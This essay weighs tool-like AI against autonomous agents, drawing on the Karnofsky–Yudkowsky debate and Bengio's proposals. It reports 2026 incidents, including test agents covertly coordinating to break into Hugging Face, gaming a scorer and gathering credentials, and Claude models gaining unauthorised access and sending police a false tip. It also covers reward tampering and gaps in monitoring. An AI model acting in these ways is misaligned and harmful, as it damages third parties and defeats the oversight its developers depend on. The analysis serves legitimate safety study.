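# Tool-like AI as an alternative to autonomous agents: the argument and its weak points

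## What is a tool-like AI, and how does it differ from an agent?

Tool-like AI, or tool AI, is a proposed form of advanced artificial intelligence that computes and reports answers, predictions or plans but does not act on them. Google Maps is the standard small-scale example. It compares routes and displays the best one, and the user does the driving. A self-driving car also plans a route, but it then drives the route itself. This makes it an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, usually over many steps. Supporters of tool AI want developers to build even very powerful systems that, like Google Maps, report their results and leave any action to people.

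LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the early debate, credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He first worked out the idea while arguing by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, about the Singularity Institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The institute was a small research organisation that hoped to build a "Friendly" AI, an agent with goals that would be good for humanity. A year later Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute. In one part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he objects that its staff assumed any artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability across most intellectual work, would be an agent.

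### Karnofsky's definition

Karnofsky defines tools and agents by comparing two short programs. Both first calculate, from a fixed body of data D, which action A would most increase some quantity P. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, showing what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions also score well. Karnofsky reasoned that the programmer can choose either ending for any program that separates calculation from execution. For example, IBM's question-answering system Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but the same software can instead list its top candidates with a score beside each.

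In *Tools versus agents* (2012), the researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a deliberately crude example. Someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans that would work, killing everyone or curing all disease. If killing everyone ranks first, an agent does it, whereas a tool lists both plans and people choose the cure.

The emails with Tallinn contain a more detailed version, which Karnofsky called the "Google Maps AGI". In slightly simplified notation the program looks like this:

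```
utility = build_utility_function(user_request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if utility(outcome) is the highest so far:
        best = action
report(best)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the user would like better. For a driver in a hurry, the number could be the negative of the travel time. Karnofsky assumed that the software would understand requests about as well as a person does.

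The loop then takes each possible action in turn. The `predict` step estimates what would happen if someone took that action, and the program applies the utility function to the estimate. If the score is the highest so far, the program keeps the action as its current best. In symbols, it looks for the action *a* that maximises *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)), where *f* is the prediction, *D* the data and *U* the utility function. The last line displays the best action in an interface like that of Google Maps, with the plan broken into parts and forecasts for different times and assumptions. The program would be an agent if it used `execute` instead of `report`.

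Karnofsky thought only the prediction step had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He asked Tallinn which function was a cause for concern, and Tallinn also named prediction. The data set stays fixed, so the program does not gather information itself. If more data would help, it can report why and suggest how to collect it, and a person decides.

Five days earlier Karnofsky had sent Tallinn a two-line version that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and then prints the prediction. That program has no utility function and does no searching, so the user has to think of the actions. Both versions count as tools, but only the later one is a planner.

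The longer sketch leaves a lot out. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, listed four necessary components that nobody had explained how to build: a way to work out what the user wants, a model of the world, a way to find good actions without trying them all, and a way to explain the result. Even route-finding software searches selectively instead of checking every possible route, and on a large map it may return a route that is only close to the best. Yudkowsky's comparison is Rubik's Cube, where counting the moves in a proposed solution is trivial but finding the shortest solution is very hard. An AGI's recommendation would therefore depend partly on the user's utility function and partly on which plans its search method finds easily.

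### Tools and oracles

Writers on AI risk already used the word "oracle" for a system limited to answering questions, but Karnofsky insisted that a tool was something else. As he read the Singularity Institute's writings, they described an oracle either as a dangerous agent kept confined or as an agent whose carefully built utility function gave it the aim of answering helpfully. A tool, he wrote, has no aims at all, and describing it as wanting something is "a category error".

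Karnofsky granted that an observer could fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, as to any behaviour, but he denied that the software contains one overall quantity that all its operations serve. The planner above does contain a utility function, but it applies only to a single request and scores plans that a person might follow. An oracle of the kind Karnofsky had in mind has a lasting utility function that scores the consequences of its own answers. Commenters on *Tools versus agents* tried to make the same distinction, though one was unsure that it would hold up.

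*Superintelligence 16* (Grace, 2014), part of a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the difference with two programs. The first searches for the plan that would yield the most paperclips if somebody followed it. It ranks a high-yield plan at the top even if the plan sounds so bad that every reader will refuse it. The second searches for the sentence that would yield the most paperclips once it appears on the screen, so it favours persuasive sentences, whether or not they are true. Karnofsky's tool is supposed to do only the first kind of search.

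Critics thought the tool was an oracle under another name. Yudkowsky called it a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle" in his reply, and Tallinn had suspected "an oracle in disguise" the year before. Karnofsky had himself told Tallinn in 2011 that he thought of the Google Maps AGI as a form of oracle.

Part of the criticism is that thinking itself requires choices. To answer a hard question, a system has to choose what to learn, which line of reasoning to follow and which of many possible answers to give. In an older essay that Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Yudkowsky argued that a system needs goals to make these choices well. He thought people miss this because telling someone the time does not feel like pursuing a goal, even though the answer depends on a whole brain and a well-made watch.

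The criticism also applies to the tool's report to its user. A plan for curing a disease might run to thousands of steps, so the program has to select what to show. Yudkowsky asked how to define a good summary mathematically and suggested something like one that brings the user's beliefs closer to reality. A program that selects its words by that standard is choosing outputs for their effect on a person, which makes it hard to distinguish from an oracle that aims to answer well.

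Karnofsky replied in a comment that the program could display its plan and answer questions about it by fixed procedures, without a utility function, and that it would contain no code for implementing anything. Yudkowsky doubted that any fixed procedure could make a superhuman plan understandable. The dispute over names therefore depends on whether reporting can remain a mechanical translation of the calculation or has to become a second search, for words that have the desired effect on the reader. Bostrom's book allows for both possibilities. In Grace's summary, an oracle may be a tool without goals or an agent that can act only by answering, while a tool is a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". That definition describes what the designers intend, so it does not rule out such behaviour appearing anyway.

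### The parts of agency

The 2012 debate mostly treated agency as something a system has or lacks. More recent work treats it as a matter of degree and divides it into parts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, distinguish three "pillars of agency". (Their lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the pioneers of deep learning.)

- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, and so the extent of its power to change things. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and still have none.
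- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and to reason with it.
- *Goal-directedness* is the holding of preferences about the world. By their definition, an agent is goal-directed if it favours one state of its surroundings over another when nothing else separates the two.

A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that has learned only to match its probabilities to the observed data is not goal-directed, because those probabilities depend only on the evidence. If its developers give one label double weight, it has a preference for that label.

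Language models can become goal-directed late in their development. A model that has learned only to predict human text has no goal under this definition. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more total reward. Later rewards typically count for less than immediate ones. For a chatbot, the reward often stands for human approval, so the model ends up favouring answers that people like, although nobody wrote that preference into its code.

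A scaffold is ordinary code that feeds a model inputs, runs its outputs and calls it again. It can produce goal-directed behaviour without further training. For example, it might put a goal into the input, ask what a person with that goal would do next, run the answer as a command, add the result to the input and repeat. The model still only predicts text, but the loop as a whole works towards the goal. Tallinn described this kind of scaffold in 2011 when he objected that someone could attach a trivial "master program" to an oracle.

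Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would eliminate most of the risk of losing control. Their design, the Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence but has no goals and can only estimate probabilities. It is closer to Karnofsky's two-line predictor than to his planner. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a follow-up paper, develops the safety argument at length.

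Researchers have not agreed on a single list of the components of agency. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences from task to task), independent operation and goal persistence, and deliberately leaves out intelligence. *Active Inference* (2026) objects to the common practice of ranking systems on a single ladder of autonomy, because autonomy itself has several dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (their causal impact on the world), goal complexity and generality.

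Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for some older systems show how much the parts can differ within one system. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and efficacy but only 2 for generality, because it only drives. The 2022 chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 gets 3 for generality and goal complexity, and 2 for autonomy and efficacy. It could take no action online or in the physical world, but it still gets some credit for efficacy because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count its influence on what people think and decide. They place it in a "mediated" environment, where a person has to interpret an output or act on it before anything happens.

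### Four systems compared

The table below applies the three pillars to four familiar kinds of system and adds autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without a person approving each step. Autonomy has its own column because it can vary independently of goals. Grace imagines a program that continually reads scientific papers and writes popular science books. It runs without supervision but does not steer towards any particular result.

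| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Displays a map | Very low: ranks routes for one request, then stops | Very low: a person starts each search and does the driving | Narrow |
| Question-answering chatbot | Produces text that people may act on | Some: training favours answers that people like | Low: a person starts each exchange | Broad |
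| Coding assistant that asks before each step | Edits files and runs commands | Higher: works towards a finished program | Low: a person approves each step | Broad |
| Agent that works alone for hours | Edits files, runs commands, often uses the internet | High: changes its approach when one fails | High: a person sees mainly the result | Broad |

The route planner and the chatbot both fit Karnofsky's definition of a tool, although training has given the chatbot something like a preference. The coding assistant is a borderline case. It proposes a command, waits for approval and then runs it, so it contains the `execute` step that Karnofsky left out. It is held back by a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or carry out each action. If the user switches off the approval requests, the assistant moves to the bottom row with the same model and the same skills. Kasirzadeh and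 Gabriel note more generally that one underlying model can have very different profiles, depending on its surroundings and its scaffold. "Tool" and "agent" therefore describe a whole arrangement of model, code and people.

### The two claims

The case for tool AI consists of two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that very capable tools are possible. Karnofsky argued that practically all existing software can run as a tool, and he expected AGI to follow the same pattern by default. He also suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence consists of separable steps of considering options, scoring them, and then acting. If so, a programmer can leave out the last step. Bengio and colleagues similarly think a system without goals could propose scientific hypotheses and design good experiments to test them.

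The other claim is that a tool would be safer than an equally capable agent. Much of the worry about agents concerns instrumental goals, which help with almost any other goal. An agent can usually achieve more of what it is pursuing by staying switched on, gaining resources and learning about its surroundings, so it may come to resist being shut down even if nobody intended that. On Karnofsky's account, a program that only calculates and reports would have no such reason to resist or deceive its users.

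He told Tallinn that if the two-line predictor worked as well as he imagined, it would be "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would serve any aim its user had. His greater worry was that a person would use it to gain control of the world.

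## Why prefer a tool to an autonomous agent?

Karnofsky held that an AGI running as a tool would be "far more safe" than one running as an agent. He started from what he called conventional wisdom about computers, that nobody should let one act in the world until they are very sure it will help rather than harm. With a tool, people can follow that rule and still use the software in the meantime.

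### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky's case rests mainly on motive. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he points out that Google Maps has no reason to trick its user, since it gains nothing when the driver takes the suggested road. It also loses nothing when somebody switches it off or rewrites it, so it has no reason to resist correction. Karnofsky expected that a tool might misread a question, score the options badly and put the wrong one at the top, but no part of the program would be working to hide the mistake. This argument assumes that the program has no goal of its own, which a programmer can check far more easily in a short piece of handwritten code than in a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from training.

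A tool also lets its user inspect a plan before anything happens. A driver who dislikes the route a navigation app suggests can change a setting and ask again, whereas a self-driving car given the same badly worded request sets off. Users of a tool therefore don't have to state every relevant wish in advance, because a bad plan will often reveal which wish was missing. This only helps if people can recognise a bad plan, which is doubtful for very complex plans.

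A commenter on the same page thought the safety of tools came largely from "increased feedback". When a person rejects a tool's proposal, the developers learn about a fault before it does any damage, whereas an agent's fault may go unnoticed until it does. Karnofsky applied the idea to the tool's proposals for collecting data, where the developers could later drop review steps that had proved unnecessary. The method assumes that a system's early mistakes are a good guide to its later ones. It would fail with a system that goes wrong only in rare, high-stakes cases, or that behaves well only while people are checking.

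Karnofsky's most ambitious claim was that a strong tool could help so much with designing a Friendly AI that it would make all previous theory on the subject "moot". Researchers could use the tool to test a proposed utility function safely before putting it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues similarly plan to use their predictor to help people build smarter systems, a job they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. This works only if somebody builds a sufficiently capable tool before anyone builds an equally capable agent, and if the tool's answers about safety are honest, so this reason depends on the one about motive.

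### How training can produce unintended goals

Karnofsky was thinking of software in which a programmer writes the objective, if there is one. Bengio and colleagues write about systems that learn most of their behaviour in training, and argue that both main training methods can produce goals nobody chose.

Reinforcement learning favours behaviour with a high expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The developers have to choose a reward they can measure, and it will match what they want only approximately. Increasing the measured reward at first also brings the system closer to what they want, but past some point it stops doing so. In an apocryphal story, a factory that had to meet a quota for the number of nails made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. A more capable system more easily finds such gaps between the reward and what the developers want. Bengio and colleagues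 doubt that anyone can close all the gaps beforehand, since a complete specification might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours.

An extreme case is reward tampering, in which a system takes control of the reward itself. Bengio and colleagues compare it to training a bear cub with fish. The cub does tricks for the fish, but a grown grizzly can take them. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory. An agent that understood this and was able to change the number could give itself the maximum reward at every step. It would then have a reason to stop people from turning it off.

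A simplified calculation shows when an agent would do better by tampering with its reward. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that honest work earns an average of *p* per step, for a discounted total of *p*/(1 − *γ*). Alternatively, the agent can earn nothing for *k* steps and then try to seize the reward mechanism. With probability *q* it succeeds and earns 1 at every step from then on, and otherwise it earns nothing. The expected total is *qγ*ᵏ/(1 − *γ*), so tampering is better when *qγ*ᵏ > *p*. For a weak agent, *q* is close to zero and honest work is better. As the agent becomes more capable, *q* rises and tampering can become better, even if the reward is unchanged. This is why Bengio and colleagues are not much reassured that today's systems cannot overpower anyone.

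The calculation describes an agent that maximises reward, which a trained network may not do. Bengio and colleagues themselves mention a video-game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin usually was. If systems often learn such substitute goals, tampering becomes harder to predict, but the broader worry about unintended goals becomes stronger.

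The other method is imitation. A language model first learns to continue text that people wrote, and those people had goals, including staying alive and gaining influence. Depending on the input, the model may write like a helpful expert or like someone who lies to get their way. Developers try to evoke only benevolent characters, but they cannot anticipate every input. Imitation also doesn't limit a system to human ability. The model learns from a vast number of writers, it can use software tools, and many copies can run in parallel and exchange information much faster than people can.

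This part of the argument also applies to many tools. A chatbot trained in the same two ways as an agent may have the same unintended goals, and leaving out Karnofsky's `execute` step would not remove them. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to change the training so that the system learns to explain what people say and do instead of imitating or trying to please them.

They admit that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, but they invoke the precautionary principle to argue for acting anyway, because the harm could be extremely severe. They cite dual-use research in biology and geoengineering as precedents. They also cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superhuman AI above 10%. For comparison, aviation regulators aim to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours, and no one can yet quantify the risks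 of AI nearly that precisely.

The principle supports caution about powerful agents, but it can't show by itself that tools are the cautious choice. A tool that helps any user with any aim could also contribute to a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and their plan includes security measures and legal controls against deliberate misuse.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Some real incidents became part of the debate in 2026. The largest began in July, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several models could hack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had to break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

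According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. METR, an independent evaluator, had sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI to investigate.

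The agents' main motive for the attack seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the correct flag by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the attack did not improve the agents' scores. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. A few agents refused to take part.

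Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) offers imitation and reward as possible explanations. He argues that agents with overlapping goals have a reason to cooperate even if nobody told them to. He uses verbs like "seek" as shorthand for what training produces and makes no claim about consciousness. OpenAI's findings fit fairly well. During a training run that contributed to its main model, complex forms of cheating became more common, and training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI thinks it began as an unintended generalisation from training agents to work in teams.

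The incident also offers some support for the idea of instrumental goals. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. The incident less clearly supports the idea of self-preservation, because METR saw agents volunteer for experiments that could ruin their own chances of success, and several crashed or ended their own runs in the process. Bengio and colleagues had allowed for this kind of behaviour by suggesting that an AI might try to preserve a set of goals rather than a particular copy of itself. But that makes the prediction harder to test, since both survival and self-sacrifice would fit it. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, though they described those systems as often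 unreliable.

The attack itself depended on autonomy, because it took thousands of actions over several days and no person approved any of them. A tool might have reported that some leaked passwords would open accounts at Hugging Face, but somebody at OpenAI would then have had to decide to break into another company. It is hard to imagine anyone agreeing to that for a test score.

The ability to find unknown security flaws would be just as dangerous in a tool if its user wanted to carry out an attack. The July agents used several such flaws. A system that could only describe the flaws could not have attacked Hugging Face itself, but a criminal could have used its descriptions to do so.

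Poor containment and monitoring also played a large part. The sandboxes could reach a shared service for installing software that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

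Critics of the tool proposal can reasonably cite that last figure, because it suggests that developers can remove most of the danger and keep the autonomy. But the number of agents matters too, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. A hundredfold reduction would still have left seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent set up the main message board. A failure rate that would be tolerable in one supervised assistant can be far too high for many agents working unattended.

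### Claude's unintended actions

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's most powerful Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in cybersecurity tests. The test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. In its own assessment, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was sometimes willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

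These cases are weaker evidence for requiring human approval than the Hugging Face attack. In a properly sealed environment, the same commands would have harmed nobody. A person approving each command might well have let them through, since the people running the test had themselves misunderstood the set-up. The reviewer would have helped only if they had noticed the evidence that Claude dismissed.

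Anthropic disclosed a different set of actions on 9 October. The best-known took place on 18 July and involved Claude Haiku 4.5. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's job was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model filled in the form, writing that it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

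Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) lists the model's instructions, which prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission, but did not stop it from filling in and sending forms. Whoever wrote the list had presumably not thought of a false police tip, a small example of the specification problem that Bengio and colleagues describe. The tip did little harm because a filter caught it as spam before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

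Of the 2026 cases, the false tip most clearly shows the danger of autonomy. It required hardly any ability, because any chatbot can make up a witness statement, and a made-up statement does no harm while it stays on a screen. The problem arose when the model submitted it. A single request for approval would probably have prevented this, since an ordinary reader can see that sending invented evidence to the police is wrong.

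Anthropic's report also describes models that exploited flaws in outside servers or got around restrictions to reach paid data. Approval might have worked less well in these cases, because a reviewer would need some technical knowledge to notice that a command bypasses a payment, and might be tempted to allow it. Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

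### What users lose when a system may not act

Most people who hand a task to software want it done, so a system that only makes a recommendation leaves them with much of the job. A traveller who is late for a flight, for example, usually wants a taxi rather than a map, because the taxi driver both chooses the route and drives.

Advice is useless for some tasks. One commenter on Karnofsky's objection listed aircraft autopilots, trading algorithms, pacemakers and robots that assist people in their homes. A pacemaker cannot wait for a doctor to approve each beat. Telling a disabled person how to get out of bed doesn't help if they need physical help with the movement.

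When there is time for approval, giving it takes the user's attention. Suppose a programming task takes 500 commands and the user spends 30 seconds checking each one. The checking takes more than four hours, possibly longer than the user would have needed to write the program alone. At five seconds per command it takes about 42 minutes, but the user catches fewer mistakes. The work also stops whenever the user is away, such as overnight.

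How much users lose by choosing a tool over an agent depends on whether they need information or need work done. A proof, a diagnosis or a design for an experiment is useful as soon as someone can read it, and Bengio and colleagues chose scientific research as a main use for their predictor. The website Keep The Future Human goes much further, arguing that tools can provide almost everything humanity wants. That is plausible for new knowledge, but much less so for the long stretches of routine work that people would most like to hand over.

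Restricting only systems with broad abilities also reduces the losses. Bengio and colleagues think a narrow system is unlikely to have the general knowledge it would need to escape human control, so an autopilot or a pacemaker can keep acting on its own. General assistants are harder cases because the broad knowledge that makes them useful also makes them risky.

Even for these, developers can choose which steps need approval. Karnofsky's plan for data collection gave the machine more freedom as particular checks proved unnecessary. A web assistant could read and compare pages and ask permission only before sending anything to another person or organisation. Under that rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 could still have explored the Philadelphia page and drafted its tip, and a person would have seen the text before it went to the police.

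## Is advice safe if a person must act on it?

Anyone asked to approve the false police tip could have judged it quickly. But people would want a very capable tool for harder questions, which they cannot answer themselves and where they may not recognise a bad answer. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* is mainly about such questions. He accepted that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design, but objected that "just make suggestions" is an instruction in English, and that the dangers return when somebody tries to write it as a program.

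Language models have since supplied rough versions of the four components that Yudkowsky found missing from Karnofsky's sketch. A chatbot can usually interpret an ordinary request, draw on broad knowledge of the world, suggest plans and explain them fluently. But Yudkowsky's examples mostly concern finding and explaining plans that are better than any a human could devise.

### Finding a plan and explaining it

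Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube to show how much the search may involve. By his account, researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. They studied the structure of the puzzle, invented new methods and had computers carry them out. He concluded that a tool able to improve on humanity's best solutions would have to do original computer science research and write its own code. Karnofsky had pictured something more modest, roughly a human's ability to predict, running on better hardware.

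The conclusion is too strong for narrow problems. Automated theorem provers have found results that had eluded mathematicians, using search rules that their programmers understood. The conclusion is more plausible for the general tool Karnofsky had in mind, which would face new kinds of problems and could not rely on rules prepared for each one. Such a tool would contain a powerful and unfamiliar process for inventing solutions, even if it only printed text.

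Explaining the result is also difficult, because the full explanation can be too long for any human to read. Suppose a player must move a pawn or lose the game, according to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. The full explanation is a tree of billions of move sequences, each ending in a position that a formula has rated. A short reason such as "it protects the king" leaves out most of what led to the choice.

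A chess player can at least make the move and see what happens. In Yudkowsky's other example, which has higher stakes, a planning tool outputs a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but nobody can confirm by reasoning alone that the protein will even fold into the predicted shape. A laboratory could make the protein, measure it and test it on cells and animals, but that takes a long time, and tests mostly reveal effects somebody thought to look for.

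Yudkowsky expected that users who had to take a dozen answers on faith would then ask for the program to favor plans they could understand. To do that, the program would have to compare explanations by their effect on the reader.

### Three ways to score an answer

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* retells, in simplified form, a commenter's example of what could go wrong. In the example, which came from Viliam_Bur, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there is no way to get rid of it, that the patient will soon and unavoidably die, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has calculated that the patient will react by committing suicide, which will get rid of the disease without any money being spent on a cure.

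The program in the example considers many possible answers, predicts how the reader will react to each and picks the one with the highest score. Yudkowsky examined three scoring rules, and each can favour a terrible answer even if the program has no malice.

| Rule for scoring an answer | Why it looks sensible | What it can favour |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate the forecast proves to be | It penalises lies | A grim forecast that the patient's own reaction makes true |
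| How good the outcome is, by the program's measure | It penalises the patient's death, if the measure includes it | A false statement that steers the patient towards that outcome |
| How happy the patient is | It leaves the verdict to the patient | Persuading the patient to take mood-altering drugs |

The accuracy rule would score an honest forecast that the patient has a 40% chance of recovery as partly wrong whatever happens, but a self-fulfilling prediction of death as perfect. The outcome rule would favor a doctor who invents test results to frighten a smoker into quitting. Some people might approve of that doctor too, but if a program did the same, they would be trusting its idea of a good outcome and could no longer believe what it told them.

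Rewarding happiness can also lead to less dramatic results than drugs. A program can please a worried patient by calling a suspicious lump harmless, or a writer by praising a weak manuscript. This rule is the closest to how developers train chatbots, although an ordinary chatbot probably does not consider its reader's possible reactions one by one.

In Bur's example, the program reports that no cure exists but counts the patient's death as one, and its measure of cost leaves out the patient's life, which any sensible measure would include. A programmer could quickly fix both of these obvious faults. Yudkowsky thought that each repair would leave another gap, and that designers who saw one would just say "that's not what I meant", though he did not claim that the failure in Bur's example was certain. His view is hard to test without a full specification of a tool, which nobody had written.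 The better reply on Karnofsky's side is that a tool should choose its answer first and its wording separately, so that the patient's reaction never affects the score.

### What a summary leaves out

Karnofsky tried to describe such a tool in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply. He used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, as his test case, though he did not recommend building it. His program would only print its plan, using a fixed procedure. If the plan looked destructive, the developers would change the program and run it again, and if it looked safe, people would carry it out by other means. They would automate more of the work only after many good plans.

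Yudkowsky answered that AIXI contains nothing a fixed procedure could print. AIXI predicts its sensory input by weighing every program that might have produced that input. One program might represent the world as atoms and another as giant moving paperclips, and none needs an entry for "patient" or "river". This objection applies only to AIXI, and Karnofsky could have picked a more readable design.

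Yudkowsky's other objection also applies to readable designs. Suppose a program proposes a plan that would free up a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. If the program doesn't represent the fact that people value music, it has no basis for listing the loss among the plan's effects. It could list every file that changes, perhaps including its own internal files, but the list would soon be too long to read. People who ask about a plan's effects want to hear about the ones that matter to them, so even an honest summary depends on knowing what people care about.

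In Armstrong's example from *Tools versus agents*, people easily reject the plan to end suffering by killing everyone, because the drawback is the plan itself. It would be much harder to reject a plan for curing disease if its worst effect were the four-hundredth item on a list of its effects, or were missing from the list.

Karnofsky replied that programmers had often solved this kind of problem. He could not understand the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but he could see from the map on the screen what the software predicted and roughly why. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good interfaces for finding that out, but neither man had checked. Yudkowsky also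 admitted that keeping parts of his own planned AI understandable might be 30% of the total difficulty.

Google Maps is a better argument for narrow tools than for general ones. Its designers knew that drivers care about time, distance and tolls, so they could decide in advance what to display. The designers of a general planner cannot do this because they do not know what users will ask about.

A plan can be dangerous even if the AI summarizes it completely and honestly. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an online essay, argues that a huge number of possible plans involve seeking power, and that most ways of seeking power are unfriendly to human values. On this view, the hard part of curing cancer with an oracle is finding a plan that works and is not hostile to people. Training the oracle to produce only plans that seem reasonable might not help, because reviewers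 would remove the plans with visible flaws and keep those with hidden ones. How much this matters depends on where the plans come from. Plans from a model trained on human writing are more likely to resemble what people would suggest than plans drawn at random from all possible ones.

Bostrom viewed oracles more favourably than Yudkowsky did, but in *Superintelligence* he too saw problems with them. An oracle that aimed to answer correctly could do so better with more computing power, so it might have a reason to take over other computers unless its designers limited its resources. Karnofsky's tool is supposed to avoid this by having no aim, but the problem with summaries applies to both.

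### How carefully people check

The argument for tools also depends on the person in the loop paying attention. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people approve actions without looking closely at them.

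In August 2026 Anthropic stopped making permission requests the default for most of its individual and team subscribers. In the new auto mode, software decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Stronger evidence comes from a test with disguised dangerous commands, in which people caught 13.6% and auto mode caught 89%.

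If an agent proposed ten such commands, people would let through between eight and nine on average, and auto mode about one. One may be enough to do serious damage. If auto mode catches 89% of such commands and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten gets through is 69%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions and found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unless Anthropic assigned the modes at random, differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of that gap. The company also has a commercial reason to prefer auto mode, which lets its models work for longer. Among its business customers, users of auto mode completed about 25% more proposed code changes. Despite these caveats, a reviewer who misses more than eight in ten disguised commands is a weak safeguard.

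People who stop approving each step don't necessarily stop supervising. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that experienced users more often let the agent carry on by itself but also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. The most trusting users let it run for over forty minutes at a time. This sort of supervision suits work that a person can undo, such as edits to a file with a saved earlier version, but it is little use once the agent has sent an email.

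*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user reads the request but still misses the problem. A calendar assistant notices that a new appointment, for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, clashes with a work meeting. It asks whether to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The assistant then emails the user's colleagues and mentions the reason. The user had approved only the change of time and never saw the email, because the request left it out, just as a summary might leave out the lost music.

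Doshi and colleagues propose asking the user less often and setting firm rules for what the assistant does on its own. The rules would block some flows of information, such as private details going into an outgoing email, and require others, such as telling everyone in a meeting that it has been rescheduled. Low-risk steps would go ahead without confirmation, and the user would decide only the doubtful or high-stakes cases. They tested this on a formal model of a calendar assistant. Without the rules, an automatic search quickly found ways for private data to leak, but with them it found none within the limited number of steps it covered. The method depends on someone foreseeing the kind of harm, which is easier for a calendar assistant than for a general adviser.

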